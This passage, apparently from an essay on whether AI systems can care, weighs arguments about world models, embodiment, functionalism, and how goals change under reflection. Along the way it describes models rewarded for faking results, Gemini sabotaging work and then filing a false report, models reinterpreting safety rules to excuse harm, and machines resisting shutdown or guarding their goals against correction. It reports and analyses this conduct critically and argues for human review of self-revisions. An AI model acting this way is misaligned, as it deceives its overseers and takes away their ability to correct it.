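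Mitchell agrees with Smith and adds that AI lacks the world model that lets people decide what to do in new situations. Her claim is harder to accept than his, because Othello-GPT learned a model of its board and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. Smith can classify both achievements as excellent reckoning, so they don't refute his point.

### Whether caring needs a body

Some people think only living things can have commitments. Mitchell says chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake. She quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden: "The robots won't take over because they couldn't care less." Hans Jonas, a twentieth-century philosopher, gave a biological reason for this kind of view. An organism has to keep taking in matter and energy, or it dies. Food is therefore good for it and poison bad, whatever an observer thinks,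 whereas giving a false answer doesn't endanger a language model in this way.

According to Keer, Smith thought the movement to give AI a body and an environment was important but not sufficient. A robot arm that grips the memory stick may still be unable to distinguish it from another that fits the same description.

Boden's remark also offers little reassurance about danger. A chess program doesn't care about winning, but it still takes its opponents' pieces very effectively. The stakes that come with having a body are also the organism's own. A tapeworm, for example, can die but has no concern for its host. Hibbard warned in 2001 that giving machines any values in their own interests would be very dangerous. A machine that could die might have a stronger reason to resist being switched off. So even if caring requires having something at stake, giving a machine a stake in its own survival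 would not make it care about people.

Functionalists deny that mental states require a living body. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour and other mental states. Caring about a garden, for example, includes noticing when the plants wilt, going out to check on them, and minding if someone replaces them with plastic ones. If a machine's states played the same role, functionalists would say that the machine cares about the garden.

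Functionalists can give a similar answer about the memory stick. Engineers could have the computer check the stick's serial number. Smith could object that the number is just another description, which a better trickster could copy. But people recognise their friends by face and voice, and an identical twin can fool them. Unlike the computer, they can find out that they were fooled, understand that they had wanted the friend and not a lookalike, and try to put things right. Functionalists would say that a machine could do that too. Their reply doesn't show that present models care about anything, but it suggests what researchers should look for.

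### Telling the diagnoses apart

A useful test would show whether an agent cares about a thing or only about its description when no reward depends on the difference. Suppose an agent looks after a clinic's vaccines and reports each day whether they are safe to use. The temperature log is normal, but an unrelated message mentions that someone moved the thermometer to another fridge. Nobody has asked the agent to investigate, and doing so would delay its other work. If the agent cares only about the log, it will report that the log is normal. If it cares about the vaccines, it will find out how cold they have been and correct any reports that turn out to be wrong.

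Researchers could run many such tests on two copies of a model that explain equally well what their users want. In training, one copy would sometimes be rewarded for faking results, and the other never would. If bad rewards are the problem, the copy that was never rewarded for faking should check the vaccines much more often and behave just as well in jobs unlike its training. If Smith is right, it should behave better only in cases that resemble its training, and should still accept unfamiliar kinds of false description. One failure would show little, because conscientious people also miss things, so the comparison would need many kinds of false description and a group of people doing the same work.

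If the copy did as well as the people, Smith's supporters could still say that nothing mattered to it. They might be right, but his diagnosis would no longer predict failure in new situations. Similarly, the randomly generated twin of a trained model may have lacked meaning, but it would have behaved exactly like the original.

The evidence so far favours the explanation from training. Changes in training have greatly reduced harmful behaviour in situations unlike those in the training data, which would be surprising if training could not fix the underlying fault. But developers knew about most of the tests they were trying to improve on, and Lynch and colleagues found new failures when they looked for them. Smith's diagnosis could therefore still be true of any failures that remain after better training.

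### When reflection changes the values

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, by contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect sufficiently capable machines to reflect on their values, and worry that this could make the machines more dangerous. They argue that a machine can judge a change to its goals only by the goals it already has, so understanding what its makers wanted need not lead it to repair flaws in its goals.

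One example is a machine that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. Suppose it expects to bake 100 if it keeps this goal and 2 if it adopts human goals. It compares the options by the number of cheesecakes, so it keeps the goal. If it finds its predictions about biology are overconfident, it will correct them, because bad predictions could lead it to bake fewer cheesecakes. The machine can therefore become better informed without ever finding a fault in its goal.

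Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, but people who learn this don't decide to spend all their time at sperm and egg donor clinics. They act on what they already value, such as love for a few children. In the same way, a machine could understand exactly what its training was for without adopting that purpose.

Reflection might even remove good values that the machine already has. Curiosity, for instance, leads people to gather information before they know how they will use it. A machine that had a similar impulse but was not fond of it might replace it with a calculation of what each piece of information is worth. Yudkowsky and Soares expect kindness to be vulnerable too. They add that small accidents can have large effects, and mention people who trace their philosophy of life to a single thought they had at age five,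 six or seven.

The argument is strong for a machine with one fixed goal that is only about cheesecakes. It is less clear for a system with many values, some of which are about its other values. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people revise their values in messy ways, and that stories and arguments have led some people to care about enslaved people they had ignored. They take this as a reason to expect machines to change in their own strange ways. But these changes in people also show that the result of reflection depends on what a mind contains at the start, and a language model's training text contains a great deal about which values people are glad to have. It is uncertain whether a model learns to endorse those values or only to describe them.

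There is good reason to expect reflection to help when a system starts with some concern for what people want. It may notice that its habit of cheating conflicts with that concern, and that it learned the habit only because a scorer was easy to fool. A model that can already say what its user would object to has the knowledge it needs to notice this conflict, so training only has to connect that knowledge to its actions. The run in which GPT-5.5 refused to mislead Marcus's investors suggests that this connection sometimes works. In the off-switch game, a system that is uncertain about people's values also has its own reason to let them correct it.

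Gemini's sabotage shows how the same process can go wrong. Its concern for the model may have been sincere, in whatever sense applies to it, but it gave too little weight to honesty and the team's right to decide. Models that reinterpreted their safety rules to excuse harmful acts made a similar mistake. In both cases, more reasoning made the harmful act easier to justify. A system that reflects therefore needs to treat its conclusions about values as fallible, as Loosemore recommended, and people need to be able to see and reject the changes it proposes.

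Such checks matter more if a system revises itself many times. Suppose each revision has a 2 per cent chance of removing the system's willingness to accept correction. The chance that it survives 50 revisions is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. If people examine every revision before it takes effect and catch nine in ten harmful ones, the chance rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90 per cent. This assumes that the system doesn't hide its revisions, and Gemini's false report gives some reason to doubt that.
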